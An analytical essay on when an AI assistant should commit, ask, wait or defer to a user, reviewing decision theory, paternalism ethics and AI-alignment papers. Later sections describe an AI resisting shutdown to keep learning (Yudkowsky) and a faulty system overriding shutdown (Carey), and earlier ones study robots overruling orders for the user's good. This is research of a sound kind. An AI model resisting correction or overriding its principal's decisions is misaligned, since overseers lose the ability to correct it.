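The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and proposes a few questions. For each question, it considers the possible answers, estimates how each would change its probabilities, and works out how much better its best action would be. The average improvement is the value of the question. The assistant subtracts a fixed penalty per question, asks the question with the highest remaining value, and repeats the process with the answer. When no question's value exceeds the penalty, it acts.

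Many assistants instead keep asking until their confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues reject this because the right level depends on the stakes and the burden of asking, so designers must retune it for every task. They illustrate this with two guessing games in which each question deducts 0.05 points. Correctly guessing an animal earns one point, and correctly diagnosing a patient earns ten. In the animal game, their assistant stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca, while an assistant with a 90% threshold continued to question 17 and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the 90% assistant stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while theirs continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

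Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians are superstitious about 5% and 95%. In the Leeds example, 95% confidence is enough to act on only because the threshold is 90%. If delay did much less harm, the threshold would be above 95% and the assistant should wait.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule in four domains: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, recommending flights, and shopping online from vague requests. They used two language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and using a confidence threshold. They report that, without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36 points.

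"Matched" slightly overstates the rule's results. In the combined animal and medical game, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the rule and 14.40 when it asked a fixed number of questions. In the shopping task, with a higher penalty per question, it scored 0.52 with the rule and 0.54 when it asked nothing. These gaps are small, and a rule that comes close to the best alternative without tuning is still useful. The rule failed more clearly when Gemini played the combined game with large penalties for asking. At 0.10 points per question, the rule scored 1.38 and a tuned confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, which scored zero, but the rule, though designed to stop asking at the right time, kept asking and scored −0.96.

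The rule can also make the assistant stop asking too early, because it accounts for only one question at a time. Three separate signs that she wants to stay, each as strong as the gym membership, would together lower the assistant's confidence that she wants to move from 0.95 to about 0.23 and reverse its decision, but no single sign would reverse it. If the assistant had to either accept or decline, and valued separately each question that could reveal one of these signs, it would give all three questions a value of zero and never ask the first.

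The tests used simulated replies rather than human participants, and the possible actions and questions were set in advance. Every question carried the same penalty, although a real person may well find the tenth more annoying than the first. In the flight task, the model's instructions also described the user's preferences as fixed. The results are good evidence that the rule balances questions against stakes better than a fixed confidence level when a user knows what she wants and answers clearly, but they don't show how well it would work with someone who is unsure, or who agrees to things just to end the conversation.

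### When some of the options expire

The Leeds example assumes that the employer will wait for ever. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions in which information improves while some options disappear. They call these "maturing" Markov decision processes, after the standard model of choices made one after another.

One of their examples is a shop that orders stock every week. The cheaper supplier takes orders only on Monday. The more expensive one takes them on Monday or Thursday, at the same price on both days, and a better forecast of demand comes out in between. All the goods arrive the following Monday. The shop therefore loses nothing by waiting until Thursday to order from the more expensive supplier, and the new forecast may improve that order. On Monday it only has to decide what to buy from the cheaper supplier.

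Their theorem generalizes this by comparing two quantities for the options that will still be open later. The information gain is how much better the decision-maker can expect to choose among them after the news than before it, if she acts at the later date either way. The delay cost is the most she could lose by taking any one of them later instead of now. If the delay cost is no greater than the information gain, she can leave all the lasting options for later without losing anything. Her best choice now is then either to take one of the expiring options or to let them all expire.

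In the one-week version of the Leeds problem, waiting gains 2.5 points from information but loses 5 from delay, so the condition for waiting is not met.

The lasting options can wait whenever the condition holds, and sometimes when it fails. One reason is that the delay cost is set by the worst case among all the lasting options, so a single option that would lose a lot of value if postponed can make the test fail even if it was never the best choice. An expiring option might also be better than any lasting one. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second theorem, which compares each lasting option separately with the best expiring one. In the Leeds case, a direct comparison favors sending the letters now, which is worth 90, over waiting a week, which is worth 87.5, but a failed test doesn't always mean that acting now is better.

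They also added a surcharge to late orders from the more expensive supplier. It remained safe to postpone all of those orders until the surcharge reached about 0.54, on a scale where the cheaper supplier's price is 1. Above that, the shop sometimes had to order early to get the best result. A decision-maker who faces no charge for waiting still has to count any later opportunities she would lose, such as a job that goes to someone else.

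An assistant can also use this idea to carry out parts of an instruction at different times. Suppose the employer wants an answer by Friday, but the landlord will accept notice at any time. The assistant has to decide about the job this week. Once it has accepted, it can wait another week to send the notice if the chance of learning more is worth the extra rent to her. If it sends both letters at the same time, she either gives up the flat too soon or loses the job.

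### Estimating the numbers badly

Critics of this approach can accept the arithmetic and still object that the assistant has to estimate p, q and L. Its estimates may be poor, especially for a person it has just met or a decision she will make only once.

The Leeds example leaves little room for error. Waiting a week gains an expected 2.5 points and loses 5, so the decision changes if the true gain is more than twice the assistant's estimate. This could happen if the assistant is right only 85% of the time when it claims 95% confidence, or if losing the flat would be three times as bad for her as it thinks. Small errors do little harm, because acting at once is only two points worse than waiting for each percentage point that her true probability of wanting to move is below the threshold. But if that probability is really 0.80, acting at once is worth 60 points, 20 fewer than waiting.

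Overconfidence is the most worrying error because it always pushes the assistant towards acting too soon. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more. More observation may not help if the assistant has the wrong model of its user.

One reply is that an assistant that always waits is relying on estimates too. If it holds the letters back at 95% confidence, with the same q and L, it is acting as though a week's delay would lose her less than 2.5 points. Horvitz similarly argues that when designers choose a threshold directly, their choice implies some view of the gains and losses, even if they never write it down. In the Leeds case, a designer who insisted on 99% confidence would imply that a mistake loses 2,000 points, ten times the figure in the example.

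The assistant may also not need exact figures. Suppose it is sure only that p is at least 0.92, q is at most 0.3, L is at most 200 and a week's delay loses at least 5 points. Waiting another week can then gain at most 0.3 × 0.08 × 200 = 4.8 points, so the assistant should act. Liu and colleagues use bounds in this way to show that an option can or cannot safely wait. If the bounds leave the answer open, the assistant knows that its estimates are too rough to decide by.

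These replies are stronger for some of the numbers than for others. An assistant that handles hundreds of small requests can check how often it was right when it was 95% sure, and correct itself. It cannot do this for an unusual decision such as moving to another city, and a lower limit of 0.92 does not help if it comes from the same mistaken model of her. The objection is therefore serious for p when the decision is large and unusual, and probably for q as well.

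It is weaker for c and L, because the assistant can get these from the user. LookOut let people set the value of each outcome or choose the two thresholds for asking and acting. The woman in the Leeds example could likewise tell her assistant once that she would hate to lose the flat, or that the employer is already impatient. She is a much better judge of both than the assistant is.

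## The case for letting the person's word settle the matter

So far the woman's instruction to accept the Leeds job has counted as evidence. It raised p, and the assistant then worked out what would probably be best for her. Several philosophers think this misses the main thing an instruction does. In their view, a competent adult who decides something that is hers to decide exercises authority, and anyone acting for her should do what she says because she has said it.

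The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose her rent is lower and the employer more patient, so that each week of waiting loses two points instead of five (c = 2). The commitment threshold rises to 1 − 2/(0.25 × 200) = 0.96, just above the assistant's confidence. Sending the letters today is still worth 90 points, but waiting for decisive evidence is worth 100 − 2/0.25 = 92. An assistant that goes by expected value will hold the letters, although she has told it to send them. If her word has authority, that assistant has overridden her, even if waiting would be better for her on average.

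### Two ways of doing what someone wants

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, who has had a stroke and needs surgery to fit a feeding tube. Bob understands the risks and benefits and refuses. His doctor should not operate, even if she thinks the surgery would be good for him. Groll then imagines a doctor who decides against surgery only after weighing Bob's refusal with everything else that bears on his welfare. She tells Bob she has decided not to operate because he doesn't want it. Bob is upset, because the decision was his to make.

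This doctor does what Bob wants because he wants it, yet Groll thinks she disrespects him. She treats his will as what Groll calls "substantially decisive", meaning that it carries enough weight to settle what is good for him. In Groll's view, she should have treated it as "structurally decisive", meaning that the question of what is good for him is not for her to decide.

Weighing a patient's wishes in this way is proper for someone like Carl, who needs the same operation and also refuses it. Carl is confused, does not grasp the risks, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. The person deciding for him may still let him refuse, perhaps because forcing treatment on him would do more harm than good. An assistant that counts a woman's clear instruction as one factor in her welfare treats her like Carl. In the original Leeds example it sends the letters, but only because 90 is more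 than 80. If the rent had been slightly lower, it would not have sent them.

Groll also compares orders with testimony. If someone knows a claim is false, hearing another person assert it gives him no reason to believe it. But if he knows an order will do no good, he can still have a reason to carry it out, provided the person who gave it had the right to do so. An assistant that only updates p treats every instruction as testimony about a hidden goal.

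Evidence of what someone wants also cannot replace her permission. Suppose the woman had given no instruction, but the assistant was 99% sure from her messages that she wanted to move. It would still have no right to end her lease. Bromwich and Millum, in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, divide competence into two rights that help explain this. One is a power to change what others may do to her, for example by consenting. The other is a claim against paternalism, meaning being overruled for her own good. She uses the power when she gives the instruction, and the claim counts against an assistant that then holds back to protect her from her own choice.

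This does not mean others must do whatever she asks. Bob can refuse surgery, but he cannot necessarily demand it, since a doctor may have reasons to decline that have nothing to do with him. On the account Groll discusses, Bob can demand only that the doctor not decline purely for Bob's good. Likewise, an assistant could refuse to forge a reference for the Leeds job, but it could not hold back an honest acceptance letter because it thinks she would be happier at home.

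### Why a good estimate of her welfare is not enough

One common defence of autonomy holds that people usually know their own interests best, and that interfering goes wrong so often that a general rule against it makes people better off. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, calls this the evidentiary view. On this view, an assistant would have less reason to defer as its predictions improved.

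Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, rejects it because respect for autonomy also covers choices that people themselves think are bad for them. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke, and a patient may turn down treatment he needs so that someone else can have it. On Dworkin's alternative, the integrity view, autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping her life according to her own character and convictions, even if she wastes the opportunity. An assistant that predicted the woman's welfare perfectly would, on this view, still have no right to decide for her.

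If the person's word settles the matter, some people will get what they asked for and be worse off. Groll says it is hard to explain why nobody should step in when a competent person really is about to choose badly, and he leaves the question open. Philosophers also disagree about whether overruling a competent adult for her own good always violates a right, the subject of Sheintul's *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022). Dworkin's answer will not convince someone who cares only about how well people's lives go.

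### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a related position from within AI research in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to what they call the preferentist approach, which models people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and makes maximising that satisfaction the AI system's goal. The Leeds table follows this approach by giving each outcome a single number.

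They argue that people construct preferences out of their values as they go along, and that some options may not be comparable at all. A woman choosing between a career in Leeds and a life near her family may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. If her values later change without any learning or reasoning on her part, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones. An assistant then can't decide what to do just by aiming to satisfy her preferences.

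Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each system to standards that suit its role. A good general-purpose assistant, they suggest, does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm other people. They think developers already train systems to such standards. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and seldom report what they would want for themselves.

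An assistant that met these standards would leave the Leeds decision to her. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not think every request settles the matter, because a person's values can take priority over what she asks for in the moment. In their example, an assistant might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm on others out of anger. They also want society to decide collectively what good assistance involves. Their argument therefore supports deference on hard personal choices more than it supports obedience in general.

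### When a disobedient robot does better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that a robot which sometimes disobeys can serve a person better than one which always obeys. In their model, a person supervises a robot through a series of separate decisions. Each possible action has certain features, and only she knows how much each feature matters to her. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or picks another. She usually orders good actions but makes mistakes, with

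P(order a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is how good the action is for her and a larger β means more mistakes.

An obedient robot carries out the latest order. An inferring robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what matters to her, then takes the best action by that estimate. Milli and colleagues compare them by the autonomy advantage, the average reward from the robot's choice minus the average reward from the action she ordered:

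Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)].

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, so any gain requires some disobedience. The best robot takes the action with the highest expected reward given everything the person has ordered. It could always have taken the ordered action, so its choice is at least as good on average and Δ cannot be negative. If she never makes mistakes, her order is always the best action and this robot always obeys. Otherwise, it gradually learns to recognise and correct her mistakes, until it obeys only the orders that are best for her. A more error-prone person has more to gain in the end, but the robot learns more slowly from her noisier orders.

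All this assumes the robot knows which features could matter to her. When Milli and colleagues left some out in simulation, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and Δ could fall below zero. It treated orders as mistakes when they made sense only in light of a missing feature. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than a purely obedient one.

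The same thing can happen in the Leeds case. Suppose the assistant still thinks, after hearing her instruction, that there is only a 40% chance she wants to move. By its estimate, declining the job is better than accepting it by (1 − 2p)L = 0.2 × 200 = 40 points. But the assistant does not know that her closest friend lives in Leeds. Given that fact, the probability is 90%, and declining is worse by 0.8 × 200 = 160 points.

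Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should begin with a trial period in which it always obeys. For each order, it checks whether it would have followed that order had it been the first the person ever gave. If the robot estimates the person's preferences by maximum likelihood, a common method, and its model has the right features, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

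That argument supports obeying only until the models are good enough. Δ measures how well things turn out for her and gives no weight to who decided. By Groll's standard, a robot that overrules her considered order still treats her as Bob's doctor treated him, however large its Δ. The proof is a stronger reason to overrule accidental orders, because someone who presses the wrong button hasn't decided anything. But the robots in the model can only obey or act differently, while a real assistant can ask her whether she meant the order.

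### Which of her statements counts

In the Greek story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. An instruction to disregard one's own later instructions is often called a Ulysses contract. An advance directive is a similar arrangement in medicine, in which a patient leaves instructions for when she can no longer decide. Anyone who wants a person's word to settle the matter has to say whether the earlier or the later word counts.

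Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later weakens and asks for one. He later pleads for one when he is about to die without it. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, and sees two possible reasons. One is that a past decision is only evidence of what someone wants now, and the plea is better evidence. The other is that the plea is a new decision by a man who is still in charge of his life.

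To choose between these, Dworkin changes the case so that an accident has left the man deranged when he asks for blood, though he will recover and be appalled to have received it. If only present wants mattered, the doctors should give it. Dworkin thinks giving it would violate the man's autonomy, because his earlier decision stands until he revokes it while competent. The expected regret doesn't settle the case, since Dworkin would give the man blood if he asked with a clear head, even if he were sure to be appalled tomorrow.

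Suppose the woman says on Monday, "Don't let me back out of Leeds, whatever I tell you later." If she calmly tells the assistant to stop on Thursday, it should stop, even if it expects her to regret this by Friday. Suppose instead that she told it to ignore anything she sends when drunk, and a barely legible message arrives at two in the morning. Dworkin's reasoning supports following the earlier instruction, but the assistant has to judge from a text message whether she is drunk. If a few hours make little difference, it can avoid doing anything irreversible overnight and ask her at breakfast.

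The hardest conflicts arise when someone permanently loses the capacity to change her instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and asks that nobody prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she forgets why this mattered to her and enjoys gardening and music. Dworkin would follow her directive, because control over her whole life includes deciding how it should end.

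Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being, and that many adapt better than they expected. Patients also forget the values behind their directives and come to care about other things. Dresser wants doctors and families to examine how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject any that would cause pain or distress.

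Dworkin can accept the evidence about poor forecasting. He says that people judge their interests badly in circumstances they have never experienced, which is one reason he relies on integrity rather than good prediction. Changes in what patients care about are a greater difficulty for him. The woman in the garden has to live, or die, by a decision whose reasons mean nothing to her and which she can no longer revoke. Dworkin also assumes that she is still the person who wrote the directive, and concedes that many of his arguments would fail if she were not.

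Agnieszka Jaworska, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, takes a position between them. She argues that people who still value things, such as their family ties, keep their authority even if they are too confused to act on those values, and that their carers should help them do so. *Advance decisions in dementia* also defends some right for patients to decide in the present, because this gives them a sense of liberty. For an assistant helping someone with dementia, these arguments favour caution before carrying out an old instruction that would take away something the person now plainly enjoys, but they are no reason to second-guess a competent woman about a lease.

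### Doubts about the instruction itself

If an instruction is ambiguous, her authority extends only to what she meant, so an assistant that doesn't know which lease to end should ask her. Groll suggests that paternalism is wrong because it means acting on the belief that a capable person will fail to judge well. Asking what she meant implies no such belief, but asking "are you sure?" for the third time may. If the assistant cannot reach her, it has to estimate the probability that she meant this lease, which is usually easier than estimating what would make her happy.

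She may also have decided without knowing something important, for instance that the Leeds office will close next year. The assistant should then tell her. Dworkin says that competent adults are free to make poor investments as long as others do not deceive them or withhold information, so an assistant that knew about the closure would wrong her by saying nothing, whether it sent the letters or kept them. If she hears the news and still wants to go, the assistant should send the letters. Telling her works less well when a deadline falls before she can read the message, and the assistant may then have to choose the action that she can more easily undo.

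If her past decision is an exercise of authority, it stands until she withdraws it, as a standing order at a bank does. If it were only evidence of what she wants now, it would lose force with every month that passed. But her decision covers only the offer she considered, so if the employer halves the salary, the assistant should ask her again. The general fact that people change their minds is not enough reason to ask again, because it was equally true when she gave the instruction.

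Pressure is the hardest case. Her father may badly want her to take the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many of a person's preferences are shaped partly by other people's wishes and values, so a woman who moves partly to please her father may still be making her own decision. The decision is not hers if he has threatened her or is typing the messages himself. Guilt, dependence and habit fall between these extremes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some social influences are oppressive but offer no test for identifying them. An assistant can ask her privately what she wants, but it must still judge how free she is to answer, and that judgment may be as uncertain as p was.

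Finally, her choice may harm others. Her word has authority over her own affairs, but if a lodger rents her spare room, the decision to give up his home is not hers alone. Groll describes an employer, Eleanor, who bans trans fats from the staff canteen purely for her employees' good, although they all object. He thinks this is wrong, but that the same ban could be permissible if her aim were to reduce the company's health-care costs. An assistant may similarly refuse, for the lodger's sake, to turn him out overnight. It should tell her that this is why, so that concern for others does not become an excuse for managing her life.

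### Letting her set the threshold

If the decision is hers, she can also decide how much the assistant checks with her first. She might tell it to pay any bill under £50 without asking, but to confirm with her before it does anything she cannot undo. It would then ask her to confirm the notice on her flat because she told it to, unlike Heitzig and Potham's robot, which asks for confirmation because people make errors.

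A user can also set the confidence thresholds herself, as LookOut's users could. A designer who insists on 99% confidence imposes a view of how bad a mistake would be, but she is entitled to make that judgment for herself and ask for 99%. Designers still have to choose defaults for people who never change the settings.

A user who tells an assistant to confirm before acting is binding herself in a mild way. If she made the rule because she tends to act rashly, she may resent it just when it is useful. The assistant can still follow it, because confirming takes her a few seconds and leaves the choice with her. If she clearly says to skip the check this time, her latest competent statement overrides the rule.

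She can also let the assistant decide. If she says, "I can't face this, do whatever you think is best," she authorizes it to weigh p, q, c and L for her. With c = 2, it should then wait for more evidence.

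## Whether uncertainty that cannot be resolved is a reason to wait

When the woman leaves the Leeds decision to her assistant, or gives an instruction it cannot understand, the assistant has to weigh p, q, c and L itself. Decision theory gives little support to the idea that permanent doubt is a reason to wait. One argument for endless hedging depends on that idea. It is that the assistant should never commit, because its confidence never reaches 1 and a wrong commitment can do lasting harm.

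### A goal that arrives by chance

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant that doesn't know a person's goal but may later learn it from her. They call this a delayed specification assistance game. A random draw fixes the goal at the start. In the version most relevant here, the person has the same chance at every step of announcing the goal in full, after which the assistant pursues it. The assistant must choose what to do until then. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver between customers, who does well to park near many likely pick-ups, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of likely orders.

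Turner and colleagues write p for the chance of an announcement at each step. It plays the same part as q in the Leeds example, so with q in its place their result is as follows. Until it learns the goal, the assistant should act as if its reward for being in situation s were

R′(s) = (1 − q) E[R(s)] + q E[V*(s)],

and as if its discount factor were (1 − q)γ instead of γ. R(s) is the reward that the person's goal gives to situation s, and V*(s) is the most the assistant could achieve from s onwards if it knew the goal. E averages over the possible goals, weighted by how likely each one is.

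At each step, the person says nothing with probability 1 − q, and the assistant continues without knowing her goal and can expect the average reward. With probability q she announces her goal, and what the assistant can then achieve depends on which options it has kept. The discount factor shrinks because the assistant may soon learn the goal, so it should give less weight to what it would do later without knowing it. The term E[V*(s)] resembles Kreps's value of a menu, since an option adds to it only by helping with a goal the person might really have.

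As q falls towards zero, so does the weight on options, and the assistant is left maximising average reward. The theorem covers only values of q strictly between 0 and 1, but Turner and colleagues note separately that maximising average reward is the best the assistant can do as the expected wait for the goal grows without limit.

Even a small q can matter to a patient assistant, because V* adds up rewards over the whole future. With γ = 0.99, one point per step for ever is worth 100 points, so at q = 0.01 the options term can be as large as the term for immediate reward. When γ = 1, the distant future counts as much as the present, and only the ability to pursue the goal later matters, however small q is, as long as it is above zero. This is because any finite period of ignorance is negligible compared with an endless future. This result is probably the best mathematical support for extreme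 patience, but it requires benefits that go on for ever and a goal that the assistant will eventually learn.

The theorem also assumes that the goal never changes, that the person reveals it all at once, and that nothing the assistant does affects when she reveals it. In practice, an assistant can often raise q by asking her, or by taking a small step and watching how she reacts. The woman in the Leeds example might realise that she wants to stay only when she sees the draft letter to her landlord. Keeping the letters in a drawer would then prevent the discovery the assistant was waiting for. The abilities in V* belong to the assistant, so building them up may also make the assistant harder to correct, as Turner and colleagues warn.

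### Waiting when there is nothing to learn

In the Leeds example, a week with the letters in the drawer has an average reward of −5. An assistant that knew what she wanted could get her 100 points, whichever aim she had. Without discounting, as before, a week of waiting at q = 0.25 therefore scores 0.75 × (−5) + 0.25 × 100 = 21.25. The table shows what happens as evidence becomes less likely, with p = 0.95 throughout.

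| Weekly chance of evidence (q) | Score for a week of waiting | Expected outcome of waiting for evidence | Expected outcome of sending the letters now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21.25 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.01 | −3.95 | −400 | 90 |
| 0 | −5 | loss without limit | 90 |

When q is zero, the assistant loses five points for each week it waits and learns nothing. Sending the letters after n weeks is worth 90 − 5n points. After 38 weeks that is −100, as bad as making the wrong choice on the first day.

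More doubt would not change this. At p = 0.55, sending the letters is worth only 10 points today and will be worth only 5 next week. Doubt that stays the same lowers the value of acting now and acting later by the same amount, so it is not a reason to prefer either. If waiting did not lower the value of sending the letters, the assistant could send them this week or next with the same expected result, but it would still lose 90 points by never sending them.

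An assistant can easily reach a point where watching a person teaches it nothing more about her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that an observer's belief in a person's true goal can stay below 1 even when she makes no mistakes. This happens when every action that is best for her true goal is also best for some other goal. Suppose clearing out her cupboards is the best thing to do this weekend if she wants to move. If she wants to stay, clearing them out and leaving them alone are equally good, and she is equally likely to do either. Seeing her clear them out doubles the odds that she wants to move from 19:1 to 38:1, which raises the assistant's confidence to 0.974. Even if she were perfectly rational, nothing she did that weekend could raise it further.

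### When waiting always looks slightly better

Someone who favours patience might reply that q is rarely exactly zero. People keep talking and acting, so an assistant can nearly always learn a little more by waiting another week. If so, acting immediately may always look like a mistake.

The philosopher John Pollock described a problem of this kind in *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983). His puzzle, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), asks when to drink EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Suppose a bottle is worth 50 points after one year, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine. The owner would always do better to wait another year, but if she waits every year, she never drinks the wine and gets nothing.

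*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls this sort of problem "discontinuity at infinity". Each choice in an endless sequence seems reasonable, and the outcomes approach a high value, yet making all the choices leads to something far worse. In the wine example, the outcomes approach a value of 100, but never drinking is worth 0.

The Leeds case would work the same way if waiting lost no points and each week's evidence halved the chance that the assistant picks the wrong aim. Sending the letters would be worth 90 points today, 95 next week and 97.5 the week after, and the value would keep rising towards 100. An assistant that always waited for the next improvement would never send them. Losing points for each week of delay, even a few, prevents this. With c = 1, the first three weeks of evidence add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, each more than the one point lost by waiting. The fourth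 would add only about 0.6, so the assistant should send the letters after three weeks, for 98.75 − 3 = 95.75 points.

If waiting has no downside, there is no best date to act, but the assistant still has to choose one. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that rational agents choose between whole plans instead of judging each action separately. He adds that there is often no best plan, because an agent can nearly always improve a plan by adding to it, and that this can't mean the agent should adopt no plan. For the wine, "drink it after twenty years" is a good plan even though twenty-one years would be slightly better. "Wait as long as waiting helps" is a terrible plan because you would never drink the wine, even though each decision to wait looks sensible.

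In *Planning Agents*, Pollock also gives a good reason to leave parts of a plan open. New information keeps arriving, and a plan with fewer fixed details is less likely to conflict with it. But an agent must decide how and when to take a step before taking it. An assistant planning a move can wait until the week of the move to choose a removal firm, but it cannot leave open for ever whether the move will happen.

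### A compromise that never ends

Unresolved doubt can still be a reason to hedge permanently, if the assistant does so by taking a compromise action instead of waiting. Suppose the woman could accept the job and commute from her present flat, and that this would be worth 40 points to her whichever aim is right, after taking off the fares and the early mornings. Committing to the move is worth 100 − (1 − p)L, so it beats the compromise only when

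p > 1 − (100 − 40)/L = 1 − 60/200 = 0.70.

If p is below 0.30, the assistant should decline the job and keep the lease. Between 0.30 and 0.70, it should arrange the commute. At p = 0.60, for example, the commute is worth 40 and sending both letters is worth only 20. At the original p = 0.95, sending them is worth 90, so the compromise is a poor choice.

Neither q nor c appears in this condition, so if p stays at 0.60 and no evidence ever comes, the commute will be as good a choice in ten years as it is today. The assistant chooses it because of the stakes. If a mistake lost 400 points instead of 200, the assistant would need 85% confidence to prefer the move, and with a loss of 2,000 it would need 97%. With a possible loss of 2,000, an assistant with 95% confidence should settle on the commute permanently, even though it expects to learn nothing more. The robot that makes 50 paperclips and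 50 staples has the same sort of reason to hedge.

Unlike commuting, waiting helps only if evidence arrives. At p = 0.60 and q = 0.25, waiting for decisive evidence is worth 80 points, twice as much as the commute. Waiting remains better until q falls below 1/12 per week, at which point the assistant should arrange the commute instead. Commuting may also let her move later, which would make it partly a way of waiting, but it would be worth 40 points even if she never moved.

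The argument for never committing is appealing partly because it equates waiting with compromise. If the doubt will never go away and a mistake would be terrible, the assistant has good reason to choose something tolerable under every likely aim. That doesn't justify leaving the letters in the drawer, which gives the woman neither the job nor a settled life at home. If no tolerable compromise exists, the assistant has to choose between the aims it has.

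### Deferring after everything has been learned

An assistant might also respond to doubt by leaving the decision to the person. Russell's argument for doing so depends on the person knowing something the assistant does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has objected that this reason no longer applies once an AI has learned all it can. His *Problem of fully updated deference* concerns very capable AI systems that people may need to shut down.

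Suppose such an AI thinks that one of three goals is right, and that people know which one and tend to act on it. It starts pursuing one goal and sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button. It should conclude that it has picked the wrong goal and let them press the button, since people will then pursue the right one. This can hold even if people are less skilled than the AI, provided that actions that serve one goal serve the others poorly.

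But the AI may do better by watching people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it gains nothing more by deferring. An AI that foresees this may resist a shutdown today so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it cannot learn the right goal from people. Yudkowsky argues that this also removes the AI's reason to defer. If people's behaviour reflects the right goal, the AI can learn from it. If people do things that are fairly good under all the remaining goals, and so reveal little, the AI can probably find something even better under all of them. If no observation gives evidence about the right goal, the AI acts as though its one fixed goal were the average of the possible goals, weighted by probability. If the only possible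 goals were making paperclips and making staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score better on that average than anything people would plausibly do. An AI that can never resolve its uncertainty can therefore choose a compromise itself instead of deferring to people.

In the Leeds example, letting the woman veto the move gained ten points on the assumption that she knew what she wanted. The remaining 5% might instead be doubt about whether Leeds will suit her, which she can't know either until she lives there. Her veto would then be no better informed than the assistant's estimate, so by this calculation it would gain nothing. That would not justify ignoring the veto, because on Groll's view she is entitled to it whatever the assistant knows.

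The argument applies less directly to today's assistants. A program that books travel has not learned everything its user could teach it, and she will usually know things about her own life that it doesn't, so it still has reason to let her interrupt it. Yudkowsky also leaves room for an AI to be cautious while it is learning, though this reason to wait ends when the learning does. For instance, the AI might put off a large action because another month of study would make it much better at the task.

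### When the assistant's model is wrong

A better argument for waiting is that the assistant's 95% confidence may come from a faulty model. The real risk of a mistake could then be much higher than 5%, and the assistant could not detect this from its own calculations.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a person who recommends actions to an AI system, which can follow her recommendations or not. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her and a safe one is worth 1. Only she knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the system values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever she recommends. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50 points, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can gain at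 most 2 in the other cases, so she expects to lose overall.

A shutdown command does not help her if the system decides whether to obey, because the faulty version calculates that carrying on is better. If the designers hard-code it to obey, she can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one anyway. She then gets 1 point when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

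The faulty system is as uncertain about θ as it should be, but it is certain of the wrong sign, so watching her for longer would not correct it. Carey points out that earlier proofs about the benefits of letting a system depart from orders assume that its beliefs about the person's goal are correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. More research on colours would not change its plan to fill the universe with paperclips.

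This argument strongly supports caution but only weakly supports delay. An assistant with the wrong model will misread the evidence that arrives while it waits, and it will use the same model to estimate what would be lost by waiting. Suppose it claims 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time. At its actual accuracy, sending letters that cannot be withdrawn is worth 70 points. If it waits a week, learns nothing useful and then sends them, the result is worth 65.

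It would do more good to make the action correctable. Suppose she can withdraw both letters at a cost of 20 points, and that she notices half of the assistant's mistakes in time. Sending them is then worth

0.85 × 100 + 0.075 × 80 − 0.075 × 100 = 83.5.

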